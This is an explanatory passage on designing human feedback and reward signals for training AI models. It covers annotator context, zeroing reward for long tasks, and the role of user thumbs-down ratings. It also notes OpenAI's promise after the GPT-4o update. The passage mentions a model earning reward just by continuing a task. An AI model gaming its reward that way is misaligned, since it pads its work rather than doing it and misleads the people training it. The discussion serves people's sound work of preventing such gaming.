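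For tasks with many steps, annotators should see a representative sample of the current model's work before they judge part of a task. This takes time in every round, and the measured effect on people's choices was small. A developer could also steer annotators by showing only the model's successes. Asking annotators which attempt shows better decision-making takes almost no extra effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak.

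Developers who want to add up scores over a long task should first make sure that a model earns nothing just by continuing. Including examples that run past the end of the task helps, though it does not set the zero point exactly. Alternatively, the model can take the highest-scoring action at each step, but this relies on annotators to foresee what will happen later.

User ratings are safer as a warning than as a main source of reward. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ignoring ratings in training would also waste a signal that is plentiful and easy to collect. After the GPT-4o update, the company also promised to let testers' doubts block a release even when trial results look good, which will sometimes delay a model that has nothing wrong with it.
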